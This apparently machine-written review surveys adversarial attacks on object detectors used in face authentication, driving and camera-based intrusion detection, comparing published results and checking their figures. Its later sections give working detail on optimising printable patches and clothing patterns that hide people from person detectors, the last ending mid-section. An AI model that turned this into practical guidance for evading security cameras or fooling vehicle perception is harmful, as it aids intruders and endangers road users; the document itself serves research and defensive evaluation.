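# Adversarial attacks on object detectors in identity authentication, autonomous driving and intrusion detection

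## What object detectors do in the three settings

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a box, a class label such as "person" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. Other software then acts on that list, often without anyone looking at the image. An adversarial attack uses an input designed to make the detector fail.

Papers on such attacks usually begin by explaining why the subject matters, and tend to cite the same few uses: checking a person's identity from their face, driving a car, and detecting intruders. They argue that errors in these uses do far more harm than errors in sorting holiday photographs. This argument is plausible, but it has several steps, and an experiment that supports one step may be irrelevant to the others.

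### From image to boxes

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the process in general terms. The detector typically divides the image into grids at several scales and produces many more candidate boxes than there are objects. Each candidate has a position, a size, a probability for each class, and an objectness value between 0 and 1, which is the model's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object of any class. The detector then removes candidates that score below a confidence threshold. Several of the remaining boxes may surround the same object, so a last step, non-maximum suppression, deletes those that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring box and leaves one box per object.

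Many detectors score each candidate box by multiplying its objectness by its class probability, then discard boxes that score below a threshold. Suppose a box around a pedestrian has an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" probability of 0.8. Its score is 0.72, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 keeps it. If something in the scene lowers the objectness to 0.6, the score drops to 0.48 and the detector no longer reports the pedestrian, even though the class probability is unchanged. The next piece of software receives a list without the pedestrian and no information about the discarded box.

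One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, predict boxes and labels in a single pass, which favours speed. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify and refine each one. Transformer detectors such as DETR predict the final set of boxes directly, without non-maximum suppression, as Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues explain in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (2024). Attacks that work by overloading that step therefore don't apply to DETR. Most detectors also contain a backbone, a general-purpose network that turns pixels into features, and developers often use the same popular backbone in different kinds of detector.

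The standard measure of accuracy is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision summarises the trade-off between the two for one class. mAP is the mean of these values over all classes and ranges from 0 to 100%.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gives a wrong output. In many experiments, the alteration is too slight for a person to notice. An adversarial patch, by contrast, is a visible pattern, confined to one area, that the attacker computes in advance and then prints or displays. *PADetBench* (2024), a benchmark for physical attacks, distinguishes digital attacks, which change the image after the camera has captured it, from physical attacks, which change the object beforehand, for instance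 with a sticker.

Attacks also differ in the error they are meant to cause. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019) describe a hiding attack, which makes the detector miss an object that is present, and an appearing attack, which makes it report an object of the attacker's choice where there is none. Chow and colleagues call these object vanishing and object fabrication, and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) calls the hiding attack a "Disappearance Attack". An attack can also make the detector put the wrong label on an otherwise correct box. Chow and colleagues demonstrate one that makes the detector label any stop sign as an umbrella. The detector still finds the person in one of their two example images and the car in the other.

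Attacks depend heavily on how much the attacker knows about the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate which changes to the image will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and observe the outputs. The attacker can still compute the attack on a different model, called the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target, which researchers call transfer. *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that shared backbones make transfer easier, since an image that corrupts the features in one detector may corrupt them in another with the same backbone.

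Attacks computed on one detector can also work on another, but not reliably. *NaturalAE* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) computed three altered road signs on Faster R-CNN and YOLO v2 and tested them on SSD, a different one-stage detector. The best success rates were 51%, 58% and 78%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) found that modern attacks transferred poorly to transformer detectors. It covers only digital attacks without patches, so it does not show how well a printed pattern would work against the same models.

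Detectors are generally harder to attack than image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. The attacker has to change the detector's output on both whether an object exists and what it is. The camera or the object may also be moving, so the distance, angle and light keep changing. Zhao and colleagues argue that a practical attack has to fool the model in most frames of a video, not just one or a few.

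### Where the detector sits in each setting

Face authentication checks from a face image that a person is who they claim to be. The detector first finds the face and passes that part of the image to separate models, which check that a live person is present and compare the face with a stored record. The detector does not identify the person, so an experiment that makes a face recogniser accept the wrong person is evidence about face authentication but not about object detectors.

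In driving, detectors find signs, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, and the planning software uses their output to set speed and direction. For example, Zhao and colleagues report that the traffic-light module of Apollo, an open platform for autonomous driving, uses YOLO. Detectors must also find objects early enough for the car to respond. Zhao and colleagues cite a Queensland government figure that a car travelling at 60 km/h on a dry road needs about 20 metres to brake, so it cannot stop in time if the detector first reports a stop sign at 10 metres.

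Of the three settings, camera-based intrusion detection acts most directly on the detector's output. The detector looks for people in video from a fence, a yard or a corridor, and the system raises an alarm if the detector reports a person where none should be. The system may also apply rules about zones and hours, and a guard may check the picture before acting. But if the detector misses a person, the guard usually has no picture to check.

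### The three-part claim

Zhao and colleagues come close to saying that object detectors are used in all three settings. Their abstract names face recognition in authentication and object detection in self-driving cars, and their introduction adds intelligent video surveillance. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) also lists autonomous driving, video surveillance and face recognition as security-critical applications of object detection.

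Other papers also list driving, but alongside different applications. Liang and colleagues add face recognition and industrial inspection, Nguyen and colleagues add security surveillance and safety-critical inspection, and Winter and colleagues add video surveillance and medical imaging. As recently as April 2026, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) opened with surveillance and driving, and stated that failures of pedestrian detection "directly threaten traffic safety and public security".

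Papers make statements of this kind to motivate their work, and their experiments seldom test them. *ShapeShifter* (2018), an early physical attack on Faster R-CNN, concludes that builders of safety-critical systems should take the threat into account, but acknowledges that it "remains to be shown" whether the attack applies to such systems.

"Intrusion detection" has two meanings. Chow and colleagues list "intrusion detection on surveillance systems" as a use of object detectors, meaning detection with cameras. In computer security, the phrase normally means network intrusion detection, which raises an alarm when computer traffic looks like an attack. Li (2024), in *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity*, describes deep learning in that field as extracting features from traffic and classifying it. The input is a numerical record of a connection, with values such as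 its duration and the amount of data sent. These systems process no images and predict no bounding boxes, so there is normally no object detector to attack.

The two senses are easy to confuse because general surveys of adversarial examples discuss vision and computer security together. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists self-driving cars, surveillance and malware detection in one sentence, then mentions cash machines with face recognition and Face ID on phones. These are all uses of deep learning, but the list would mislead a reader who took it as a list of uses of object detectors.

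Network intrusion detection can therefore support the argument only by analogy. The analogy has some force because both kinds of model learn from data and can give wrong outputs on inputs that an attacker has designed. But success rates against one do not apply to the other, and altered attack traffic must still work as an attack, while a person wearing a printed pattern can walk through a gate as before. Li describes the same difficulty for malware, where each change risks breaking the program, and treats it as an open question whether adversarial examples do enough damage in practice.

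### The argument step by step

The case for higher stakes in these settings rests on five premises:

- An attacker can make the detector fail.
- Somebody gains from the failure.
- That person can reach the detector's input.
- The system acts on the detector's output.
- The resulting harm is serious.

All five have to hold in the same setting, for the same attack. Most of the literature concerns the detector's failure, which is well established on stored images. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* reports that adversarial examples can bring average precision close to zero.

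Researchers disagreed early on about whether adversarial examples could fool a detector with a moving camera. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, reported that existing physical examples did not disrupt detection from a moving platform. They thought that the effect depended on the scale at which the camera views the pattern, so a car would misread a stop sign only within a small range of distances. They wrote that adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity if nobody could build ones that work in most viewing conditions. Zhao and colleagues later reported attacks that worked from 1 to 25 metres, which answers much of that objection for the detector, although a detector's error does not necessarily cause the car to make one.

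Many digital attacks are less of a threat to deployed systems because they assume that the attacker can alter the pixels that enter the model. In a deployed system those pixels come from the system's own camera, so Xue and colleagues assume an attacker who can only print something for the camera to photograph. An attacker who had broken into the software between the camera and the model could change the pixels, but could probably also change the detector's output, and would then not need an adversarial example.

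The system's response is the premise that introductions most often pass over. The word "directly" in the 2026 paper on pedestrian detection leaves out what comes between a missing box and an injured person: the boxes from earlier frames, any other sensors, the planning software and, in many cars, a driver. Some or all of these may also fail, but showing that they do requires separate evidence.

### Why a chosen error is worse than a random one

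Every detector makes mistakes without anyone's help, and engineers design systems to tolerate them. It is fair to ask what an attack adds.

Averaging over frames protects against errors that come and go, but much less against errors caused by a pattern that stays in view. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten, at random and independently, the chance that it misses the same pedestrian in ten frames running is one in ten billion, so the misses have little effect on software that combines several frames. If the pedestrian stands beside a pattern that causes a miss in nine frames out of ten, the chance of ten misses in a row is about 35%. The principle holds in practice, but these illustrative figures exaggerate the difference because ordinary errors are not independent. A person in dark clothing at dusk, for example, is hard to detect in every frame.

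The attacker also chooses when the detector fails. A random miss by a security camera matters only if an intruder is there at that moment, but an intruder with a working pattern can cause a miss when they are in view. A good mAP doesn't offer much reassurance, because it measures average performance on test images that weren't chosen to make the model fail, and an attacker needs only one kind of image on which it does.

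### Four questions, and two ways to fail

The premises raise four questions about each setting: who gains from a detector's error, whether that person can influence the input, what steps come between the detector's output and the resulting action, and who is harmed by the error.

The three settings differ in who gains from an attack and who is harmed. Someone who defeats face authentication may gain access to an account, which harms its owner or the bank. An intruder who evades a camera gains entry, which harms the site's owner. It is harder to say who gains when an attack makes a stranger's car miss a stop sign. The motive would have to be sabotage, malice or perhaps a staged insurance claim, and the people harmed are passengers and other road users.

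Whether a system fails open or closed matters as much as the size of the error. A system fails open when an error lets the attacker through, and fails closed when an error blocks or stops the process. In driving, there may be no one to let through, so failing open means the car keeps going when it should have stopped. The same model error can cause either kind of failure, depending on what the system does next.

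| Setting | The model misses something real | The model reports something that is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Face authentication | No face to compare, so the user stays locked out: closed | Later checks receive something that is not a face and should reject it: closed |
| Driving | The car carries on past a sign or towards a person: open | The car brakes for nothing: closed |
| Camera-based intrusion detection | No alarm: open | A false alarm, and a guard goes to look: closed |
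| Network intrusion detection (no object detector) | The attack traffic passes: open | The system flags or blocks legitimate traffic: closed |

Face authentication differs from the other two settings because an impostor cannot get in by hiding their face from the detector. If the system finds no face, it admits nobody. To be accepted as someone else, the attacker has to defeat the models that run after the detector. Hiding a face does help when a camera is searching a crowd for wanted people, because a wanted person whose face the detector misses can walk past unidentified.

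Failing closed is often safer than failing open, but it still has risks. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for a falsely detected pedestrian may cause a collision, and guards who have answered a dozen false alarms in one night may be slow to answer the next alarm.

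## Experiments on stored images

Most research on attacking detectors uses stored images. The experimenter takes a public collection of labelled photographs, alters the pixels in each file and runs the detector on the result. These experiments are inexpensive and repeatable, and the labels make it easy to count the detector's errors. Several experiments described below use PASCAL VOC or the larger COCO collection, which covers 80 classes of common object.

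### From training to attack

A developer trains a detector by reducing its loss, a number that measures how far the detector's output is from the correct labels. Chow and colleagues write the loss as a sum of three parts:

L = L_obj + L_box + L_class

L_obj is large when the detector gives a low objectness score to a real object or a high one to empty background. L_box measures errors in the boxes' position and size, and L_class measures errors in their labels. During training, the images stay fixed while an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss.

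A white-box attacker uses the same machinery with the roles exchanged: the parameters stay fixed and the pixels change. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise or lower the loss. The attacker picks a loss that expresses the error they want, moves every pixel a small step in the useful direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats. In TOG, the family of attacks that Chow and colleagues developed, each step has this form:

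new image = clip(current image − α × sign(gradient of the attacker's loss))

Here α is the size of the step. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, so all pixels move by the same amount. The clip function keeps each pixel within a fixed limit of its original value, so that the alteration is hard to see. Common limits are 8/255 and 10/255, which allow each colour value to change by at most 8 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. Other attacks limit the number of altered pixels or the total size of the change. Patch attacks usually allow any change, but only within one area.

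### Vanishing, appearing and mislabelled objects

TOG comes in four versions, which differ in the loss they use and in whether each step raises or lowers it.

| Intended error | Loss | Each step |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | All three parts, measured against the true objects | Raises it |
| Objects vanish | L_obj, measured against an empty list | Lowers it |
| False objects appear | L_obj, measured against an empty list | Raises it |
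| Objects change label | All three parts, measured against the true boxes with labels of the attacker's choice | Lowers it |

The vanishing and appearing attacks both compute the same loss against an empty list of objects. The vanishing attack lowers this loss, which reduces objectness scores across the whole image, while the appearing attack raises it, which increases the scores, even over bare road.

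If a car has an objectness of 0.9 and a class score of 0.95, and the detection threshold is 0.5, lowering only the objectness to 0.4 reduces the product from 0.855 to 0.38 and hides the car, as with the pedestrian in the earlier example. An attack on the label alone would have to lower the class score below about 0.56. Even then, if the score for "truck" rose far enough as the score for "car" fell, the detector would report a truck in the same place, and the planning software would still have an obstacle to avoid.

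### Flooding the last step

Attacks can also target non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes overlapping candidate boxes. In *Daedalus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) computed images that raise the confidence of these boxes and shrink them until they hardly overlap. Nearly all the boxes then remain, and the output fills with false objects. Wang and colleagues report a false positive rate of 99.9% and an mAP of 0.

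Later attacks add boxes to slow the detector down. Non-maximum suppression compares boxes with one another, so its running time can grow much faster than the number of boxes. Going from 100 boxes to 10,000 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to nearly 50 million. According to *TrackFlood* (2026), earlier attacks of this kind leave the real detections in place and make the detector take up to ten times as long. At ten times as long, a detector that normally needs 30 milliseconds would take 300, during which a car at 60 km/h travels five metres. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) warns that the extra work could also drain the batteries of devices that run on them.

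Detectors without non-maximum suppression avoid this slowdown. However, *TrackFlood* reports that an attacker can still make them produce many phantom boxes, which overload the tracker, the software that links boxes from one frame to the next.

### From DAG to objectness attacks on street images

Xie and colleagues extended gradient attacks from image classifiers to detectors in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017). Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), assigns each candidate region a random wrong label. It then subtracts the wrong label's score from the correct label's score in each region and reduces the sum of these differences step by step. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports a maximum of 150 steps for detectors.

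DAG uses only the classification part of the loss and needs region proposals, so it applies directly only to two-stage detectors. TOG has no such restriction. In Chow and colleagues' tests on VOC, DAG cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 67.4 to 3.6 in about 8 seconds per image. TOG cut it to 2.6 in under 2 seconds and also cut the mAP of YOLOv3 and SSD to below 1. DAG was slower, but its changes to the images were much fainter.

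*DPatch* (2018) reports that the original adversarial patch, which fools image classifiers, has no effect on Faster R-CNN or YOLO. Faster R-CNN classifies about 20,000 regions in an image, far more than such a patch can influence. *DPatch* therefore trained its patch to attack box positions and labels together. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels could then stop the detector from locating objects correctly, or make it detect only the patch. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) points out that the method did not keep the patch's pixel values within the range of a real image, so the patch could not be printed.

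Later patches needed very little space. In *RPATTACK*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) searched for the most influential pixels and gradually discarded the rest. They report that changing 0.32% of the pixels, about 600 in a 500 by 375 image, made YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN miss every object.

Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, compared attacks on the three parts of the detector's loss. They attacked YOLOv4 on KITTI, a collection of street images, and on the traffic-related part of COCO, using ten steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. On KITTI, where the clean mAP was 80.1, attacking objectness lowered mAP by 55.8 points, attacking box position by 10.7 and attacking labels by 9.6. On the COCO images, where the clean mAP was 66.1, the drops were 47.1, 3.2 and 3.6 points, respectively. A single-step attack on objectness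 lowered mAP on KITTI by 27.3 points, about half as much as the ten-step attack.

Their abstract describes the objectness attack as 45.17% more effective than the alternatives on KITTI. The figure is a difference in mAP points, 55.83 minus 10.66. It leaves out the closest competitor, an attack on all three parts at once, which took off 55.5 points. An attacker who used the whole training loss would therefore have done almost as well. The result is mainly a warning about earlier studies, because tests that left out objectness could badly understate how vulnerable a YOLO detector is.

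Choi and Tian's example images show many false objects under the objectness attack. The mAP combines false and missed objects in one number, so a fall of 55.8 points does not show how much each contributed, although the two errors have different consequences for a car.

### One comparison under the same rules

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because the detectors, images, limits and definitions of success vary. Nguyen and colleagues therefore reran five open-source attacks under common conditions on the 5,000 validation images of COCO 2017. They allowed each attack ten queries, or rounds in which the attack obtains the detector's output and updates the image. Attacks could change pixel values by up to 10/255, except for the two patch attacks, DPatch and DPAttack. CAT and EBAD are designed for transfer and were computed here on both detectors at once. The percentages below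 were calculated from the scores.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN (clean mAP 58.1) | YOLOv3 (clean mAP 52.8) |
|---|---|---|
| TOG, any error | 25.8 (−55.6%) | 21.7 (−58.9%) |
| TOG, vanishing | 40.2 (−30.8%) | 32.1 (−39.2%) |
| TOG, false objects | 45.0 (−22.5%) | 38.3 (−27.5%) |
| EBAD | 45.0 (−22.5%) | 42.4 (−19.7%) |
| DPAttack | 46.5 (−20.0%) | 45.0 (−14.8%) |
| CAT | 48.4 (−16.7%) | 44.3 (−16.1%) |
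| DPatch | 54.4 (−6.4%) | 50.7 (−4.0%) |

Three of the percentage drops that Nguyen and colleagues report do not match their own scores. They report a 60.22% drop for TOG's untargeted attack on YOLOv3, but a fall from 52.8 to 21.7 is 58.9%. They report 14.77% for TOG's false objects on Faster R-CNN, where the scores give 22.5%, and 22.68% for DPAttack on YOLOv3, where the scores give 14.8%. TOG's untargeted attack ranks first with either the reported or the recalculated percentages. It was also fast, taking under 4 seconds per image on Faster R-CNN and under 1 second on YOLOv3.

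The ranking depends on the measure. Nguyen and colleagues note that some attacks do not aim to lower mAP. A vanishing attack that reliably hid one person would be enough for an intruder, but it would barely lower mAP averaged over 80 classes.

DPatch's poor result reflects how it was tested. Nguyen and colleagues used another team's reimplementation and allowed ten rounds, while the original needed thousands. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) lists the original result as a fall in mAP from 65.7 to zero on VOC. The 6.37% fall on Faster R-CNN therefore indicates how DPatch performs with very little computation, but it is a poor guide to patches in general.

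Nguyen and colleagues then tested how well EBAD transfers between detectors. Using 500 images, they computed the attack on each of seven detectors and tried the altered images on all seven, which gives 49 pairs of surrogate and victim. When surrogate and victim differed, each victim lost on average between 4.4% and 11.1% of its mAP. The largest loss for any such pair was 19.1%, when images computed on Faster R-CNN were tested on RetinaNet, a one-stage detector. White-box and black-box tests can rank detectors quite differently. A version of YOLOv3 with a small backbone lost more than any other detector (43.4%) when the attack was computed on that same model, but lost the least on average when it was computed on a different one.

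The final experiment used groups of up to four surrogates against a much wider range of victims. The text gives 26 victims, but the table of results lists 23, including some of the surrogates. Random noise of the same size reduced these detectors' performance by 2% to 6%. With four surrogates, versions of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet that the attack had not used lost about 23%. RTMDet, a more recent one-stage detector, lost 10% to 12%. GLIP and Grounding DINO, which learn from images paired with text and can look for objects described in words, lost 6% to 14% and 6% to 9% respectively, roughly three times as much as they lost from random noise.

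Nguyen and colleagues suggest that newer designs and larger training sets may both contribute to this resistance, but the experiment cannot separate their effects. Detection of small objects remained vulnerable. The larger Grounding DINO lost 3.5% on large objects and 14.2% on those smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, as a distant pedestrian would be in a car's camera image.

### Transformer detectors

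DETR's small losses in the 49-pair experiment probably reflect an attack poorly suited to the model rather than robustness. DETR lost 8.0% when the attacker had full access to it, which is no more than the 8.8% it lost on images computed on RetinaNet without that access. Stronger attacks have since confirmed this explanation.

Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) explain in *Corrupting Attention* why older methods are less effective against detectors like DETR. Older methods such as DAG and TOG target region proposals, anchors or objectness scores, but DETR has no dense map of objectness values to raise or lower.

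The detector's encoder relates each part of the image to the others through attention. For each location, it computes a set of weights that add up to one and determine how much information the location takes from everywhere else. Jayasundara and colleagues attack these weights without using the detection loss. They find the locations inside the detected boxes, choose a corrupted set of weights for each, such as equal weights for the whole image, and alter the pixels until the real weights approach the corrupted ones. The locations on a pedestrian then receive much the same blurred summary as those on a parked van, so the later stages can no longer identify and locate the objects.

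With a limit of 8/255 and ten steps, this attack cut the mAP of DETR from 42.1 to 0.97. DINO, a later relative of DETR, fell from 56.8 to 1.44. Random changes of the same size left the two at 39.9 and 56.2, so the damage came from the design of the changes. The largest model tested, with over a billion parameters, fell from 62.1 to 11.6. These scores appear to use a stricter form of mAP than those in the comparison above, so only the relative falls can be compared. DETR's score fell by about 98% here and by 8% in the earlier comparison. Nguyen and colleagues' low figure was due to the attack they used.

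### Why attacks transfer badly between designs

An attack guided by one model's gradient may not work on another model. Two detectors may agree on nearly every ordinary photograph and still respond differently to tiny changes in the pixels, since nothing in their training requires them to respond to those changes in the same way. An altered image transfers to the extent that the two models rely on the same features, and an attack aimed at a component that the second model lacks may have little effect.

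A shared backbone does not ensure that attack images made for one detector will work on another. In Chow and colleagues' tests, Faster R-CNN and SSD both used the VGG16 backbone. Images that lowered Faster R-CNN's score to 2.6 left the smaller SSD at 75.8, compared with 76.1 without an attack. Images computed on the larger SSD, however, lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 67.4 to 36.0. In the 49-pair experiment, four detectors used the same ResNet-50 backbone. RetinaNet's score fell by 10.5% to 19.1% on images computed on the other three, while DETR's always fell by less than 9%.

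Adversarial images transfer better between detectors with similar designs. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) tested them within the DETR family and on Faster R-CNN. According to Jayasundara and colleagues, the images transferred readily within the family but far less to Faster R-CNN. Images that Jayasundara and colleagues computed themselves on DETR cut the score of a version of DINO from 49.2 to 12.2.

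An attacker can make an attack more likely to transfer by computing the image on several models at once, which favours changes that work on all of them. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, going from two surrogate models to four raised DETR's loss from 16.6% to 25.5%. DETR did no better than Faster R-CNN, so its transformer design gave it little protection. Making larger changes to the image can also help. Chow and colleagues found that UEA, which alters pixels about eleven times as much as TOG, transferred best from Faster R-CNN, but its changes were also the easiest to see.

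The evidence for weak transfer is mixed. Jayasundara and colleagues' table shows surrogate attacks reducing DETR's mAP from 42.1 to between 6.0 and 28.6, a loss of about a third even for the weakest attack, although the paper describes DETR as "largely intact". These attacks made larger pixel changes than Jayasundara and colleagues' own attack, and the most successful one took more than 3,000 steps.

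*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports that images computed on YOLOv8 succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 80.4% of cases and against RetinaNet in 84.4%, compared with 16.2% for DAG on the same task. The 80.4% is a success rate, not a fall in mAP. Nguyen and colleagues left success rates out of their comparison because each study defines them differently.

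### Attacks with limited queries

An attacker who can submit images and read the results does not need a surrogate. They can try small changes and keep those that lower the score. But Nguyen and colleagues cite attacks that allow between 5,000 and 100,000 queries per image, and consider this many impractical because the operator of a system could easily notice.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues tried to reduce the number of queries and the size of the patch. Their method chooses a promising place in the image, tests random variations of a small patch there, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. An attack counts as a success if the confidence of the image's top class falls by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less. The method succeeded on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer detector. The median patch covered 8.3% of the image on YOLOv5.

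Some details weaken these results. The median number of queries for YOLOv5 is 49 in the text but 1,079 in the results table. For Faster R-CNN, the table lists a confidence drop of 0.075, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of nearly 90% when each success requires a drop of 0.25. The definition of success also considers only the original label, so some successes leave an object in the output. In one published example, the detector labels a bicycle as a motorbike after the attack.

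Many deployed systems reveal no confidence scores. Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, assume that the attacker obtains only boxes and labels. They cover up parts of an image to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the detection, then disturb only those. In 62.45% of cases some of these pixels lay outside the object's box, which means that changing an object's surroundings can sometimes hide the object. On YOLO, blurring or shifting these pixels once, without refinement, removed the detection in only 7.8% of cases for pixels inside the box and 3.3% for pixels outside it. On RT-DETR, a transformer detector, it did so in 0.1% or less. The full method, which refines the change over many attempts, does considerably better.

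### Control of the pixels

Stored images work well for showing that detectors have this weakness and for comparing models, because every model receives the same files under the same limits. The weakness appears in one-stage, two-stage and transformer designs, and random noise of equal size does little harm. But the experiments assume that the attacker can change the image after capture, while an intruder at a fence can change only the scene in front of the camera.

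The difference matters because the changes are easily disrupted. Chow and colleagues computed TOG images for Faster R-CNN at 600 by 600 pixels, which brought its mAP to 2.6. When they resized the same images to 300 by 300 for the same detector, the mAP was 50.2, against 65.3 for unaltered images at that size, so shrinking the images had undone most of the attack. A real camera adds noise, blur and compression, and attacks meant for print have to allow for these from the start.

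Most of these attacks are also too slow for a camera that delivers 25 frames a second, because they compute a separate change for every image, which takes a few seconds. TOG has a universal version that uses a single precomputed change for many images, but an attacker would still have to insert it into every frame.

The assumption does hold for online services that accept image files, because the attacker supplies every pixel. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an attack that, without prior knowledge of the model, created phantom objects in several common detectors and in Google's Vision API, an image-recognition service. Cameras in cars and security systems normally send images directly to the detector. Face authentication falls between these cases, because customers who verify their identity remotely often use a phone or computer they control.

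## Printed patterns against camera-based intrusion detection

The attacker's task is simpler in camera-based intrusion detection than in the other two settings. The intruder wants the detector to miss them, so that the system raises no alarm. Anything they wear or carry appears in the detector's input, so they need no access to the camera or its software.

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) presented a printed pattern for hiding people from detectors. They considered attacks unlikely against systems that detect falls among elderly people, but a real concern for systems that guard buildings. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes their work as the first physical attack on person detection. Earlier printed attacks had mostly targeted stop signs, which all look much alike, whereas people differ in size, clothing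 and posture and have no fixed place for a pattern.

### How a pattern survives printing and movement

An intruder needs a single pattern, printed in advance, that works as they move and the light changes. The usual method is called expectation over transformation. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the pattern δ that minimises

average over images x and random transformations t of f(x with t(δ) added)

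Here f is the attacker's loss, for example the highest objectness score the detector gives any box. A program places the current pattern on people in stored images, randomly varying the pattern's appearance each time, then runs the detector and adjusts the pattern to lower the average loss. Thys and colleagues varied the pattern's size, brightness and contrast, added noise, and rotated it by up to 20 degrees in either direction.

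Suppose one pattern lowers a person's detection score to 0.1 in one view but leaves it at 0.9 in nine others, while a second pattern lowers it to 0.4 in all ten. The method selects the second pattern because its average score is 0.4, compared with 0.82 for the first. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the second pattern hides the person in all ten views, while the first does so in only one.

Thys and colleagues added two penalties, both from earlier work on printed glasses that fool face recognition:

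L = α L_nps + β L_tv + L_obj

L_nps = sum over pixels p of the smallest |p − c| among the printable colours c

L_tv = sum over positions i, j of √((p_i,j − p_i+1,j)² + (p_i,j − p_i,j+1)²)

L_obj is the highest objectness in the image. L_nps, the non-printability score, grows as the pattern's colours move away from those a printer can produce. L_tv, the total variation, grows when neighbouring pixels differ, so minimising it produces smoother areas of colour. The weights α and β set how much each penalty counts.

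The smoothness penalty is included because cameras lose fine detail. From far enough away, a fine black and white chequerboard looks plain grey and loses any effect it had on the detector. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that the penalty made almost no difference to the strength of their own patterns in tests on stored images. This is unsurprising, since such tests don't involve printing the pattern or photographing it.

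### From a held board to a moving T-shirt

Thys and colleagues tested their patterns against YOLOv2 on stored photographs of pedestrians. They counted only people whom YOLOv2 had found in the unaltered photographs, so recall, the share of people found, started at 100%. The pattern that lowered objectness cut recall to 26.46%. The pattern that lowered only the "person" score cut it to 77.58%, and the one that lowered the product of the two scores cut it to 39.31%. A patch of random noise left recall at 87.14%, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect.

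In a well-known demonstration, Thys and colleagues had a person hold a printed board about 40 cm across. They judged the result from video and gave no success rate, but wrote that the board seemed to work quite well if the person held it in the right position. They also acknowledged that their patterns did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, moved the pattern onto clothing and tested it on video. Fabric folds as the wearer moves, and rotation and scaling do not reproduce those folds. They therefore printed a chequerboard on a T-shirt, filmed a person moving in it, tracked how its corners shifted between frames, and added these distortions to the random transformations. They also replaced the printability penalty with a formula that predicts how each digital colour will look on cloth, which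 they fitted using a colour palette printed on a shirt.

On stored test videos, their pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 74% of frames and from Faster R-CNN in 61%. When people wore the printed shirt in front of a phone camera, the rates were 57% and 47%. Without the fold model, the rates were 37% and 26%. A shirt made with Thys and colleagues' method achieved 18% and 14%.

In the filmed trials, the shirt succeeded against YOLOv2 in 64% of frames indoors and 47% outdoors. It worked well up to about 4 metres from the camera and 20 degrees off centre, but much less well at 30 degrees. Beyond 7 metres, the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. The success rate was 32% when the wearer sat down, which hid part of the shirt. Busy backgrounds mattered less, and the rate was 54% at a crowded crossroads.

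Xu and colleagues set the detection threshold at 0.7, which favours the attack. A person with a score of 0.6 counts as hidden in their test, but would trigger an alarm in a system with a threshold of 0.5.

On stored video, a shirt designed for either YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN succeeded against the other detector in only 10% to 13% of frames, while a pattern designed for both succeeded in 53% of frames on YOLOv2 and 47% on Faster R-CNN. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) studied this problem more broadly by training patterns on single detectors and on groups, then measuring how well the patterns carried over to other detectors, image collections and classes of object. They also tested printed posters and clothes.

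Success rates from this period vary widely. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), which also modelled wrinkles and the curve of the body, reports success rates against YOLOv2 of up to 100% for a person standing still and 77% for one moving. The two studies did not use a common set of distances, thresholds and postures, so these figures do not establish that its pattern was better than Xu and colleagues'.

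### Whole garments and retests

A pattern on the chest doesn't hide the wearer from a camera behind them. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with AdvTexture, a repeating pattern that can cover a whole garment. The team made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from fabric printed with it.

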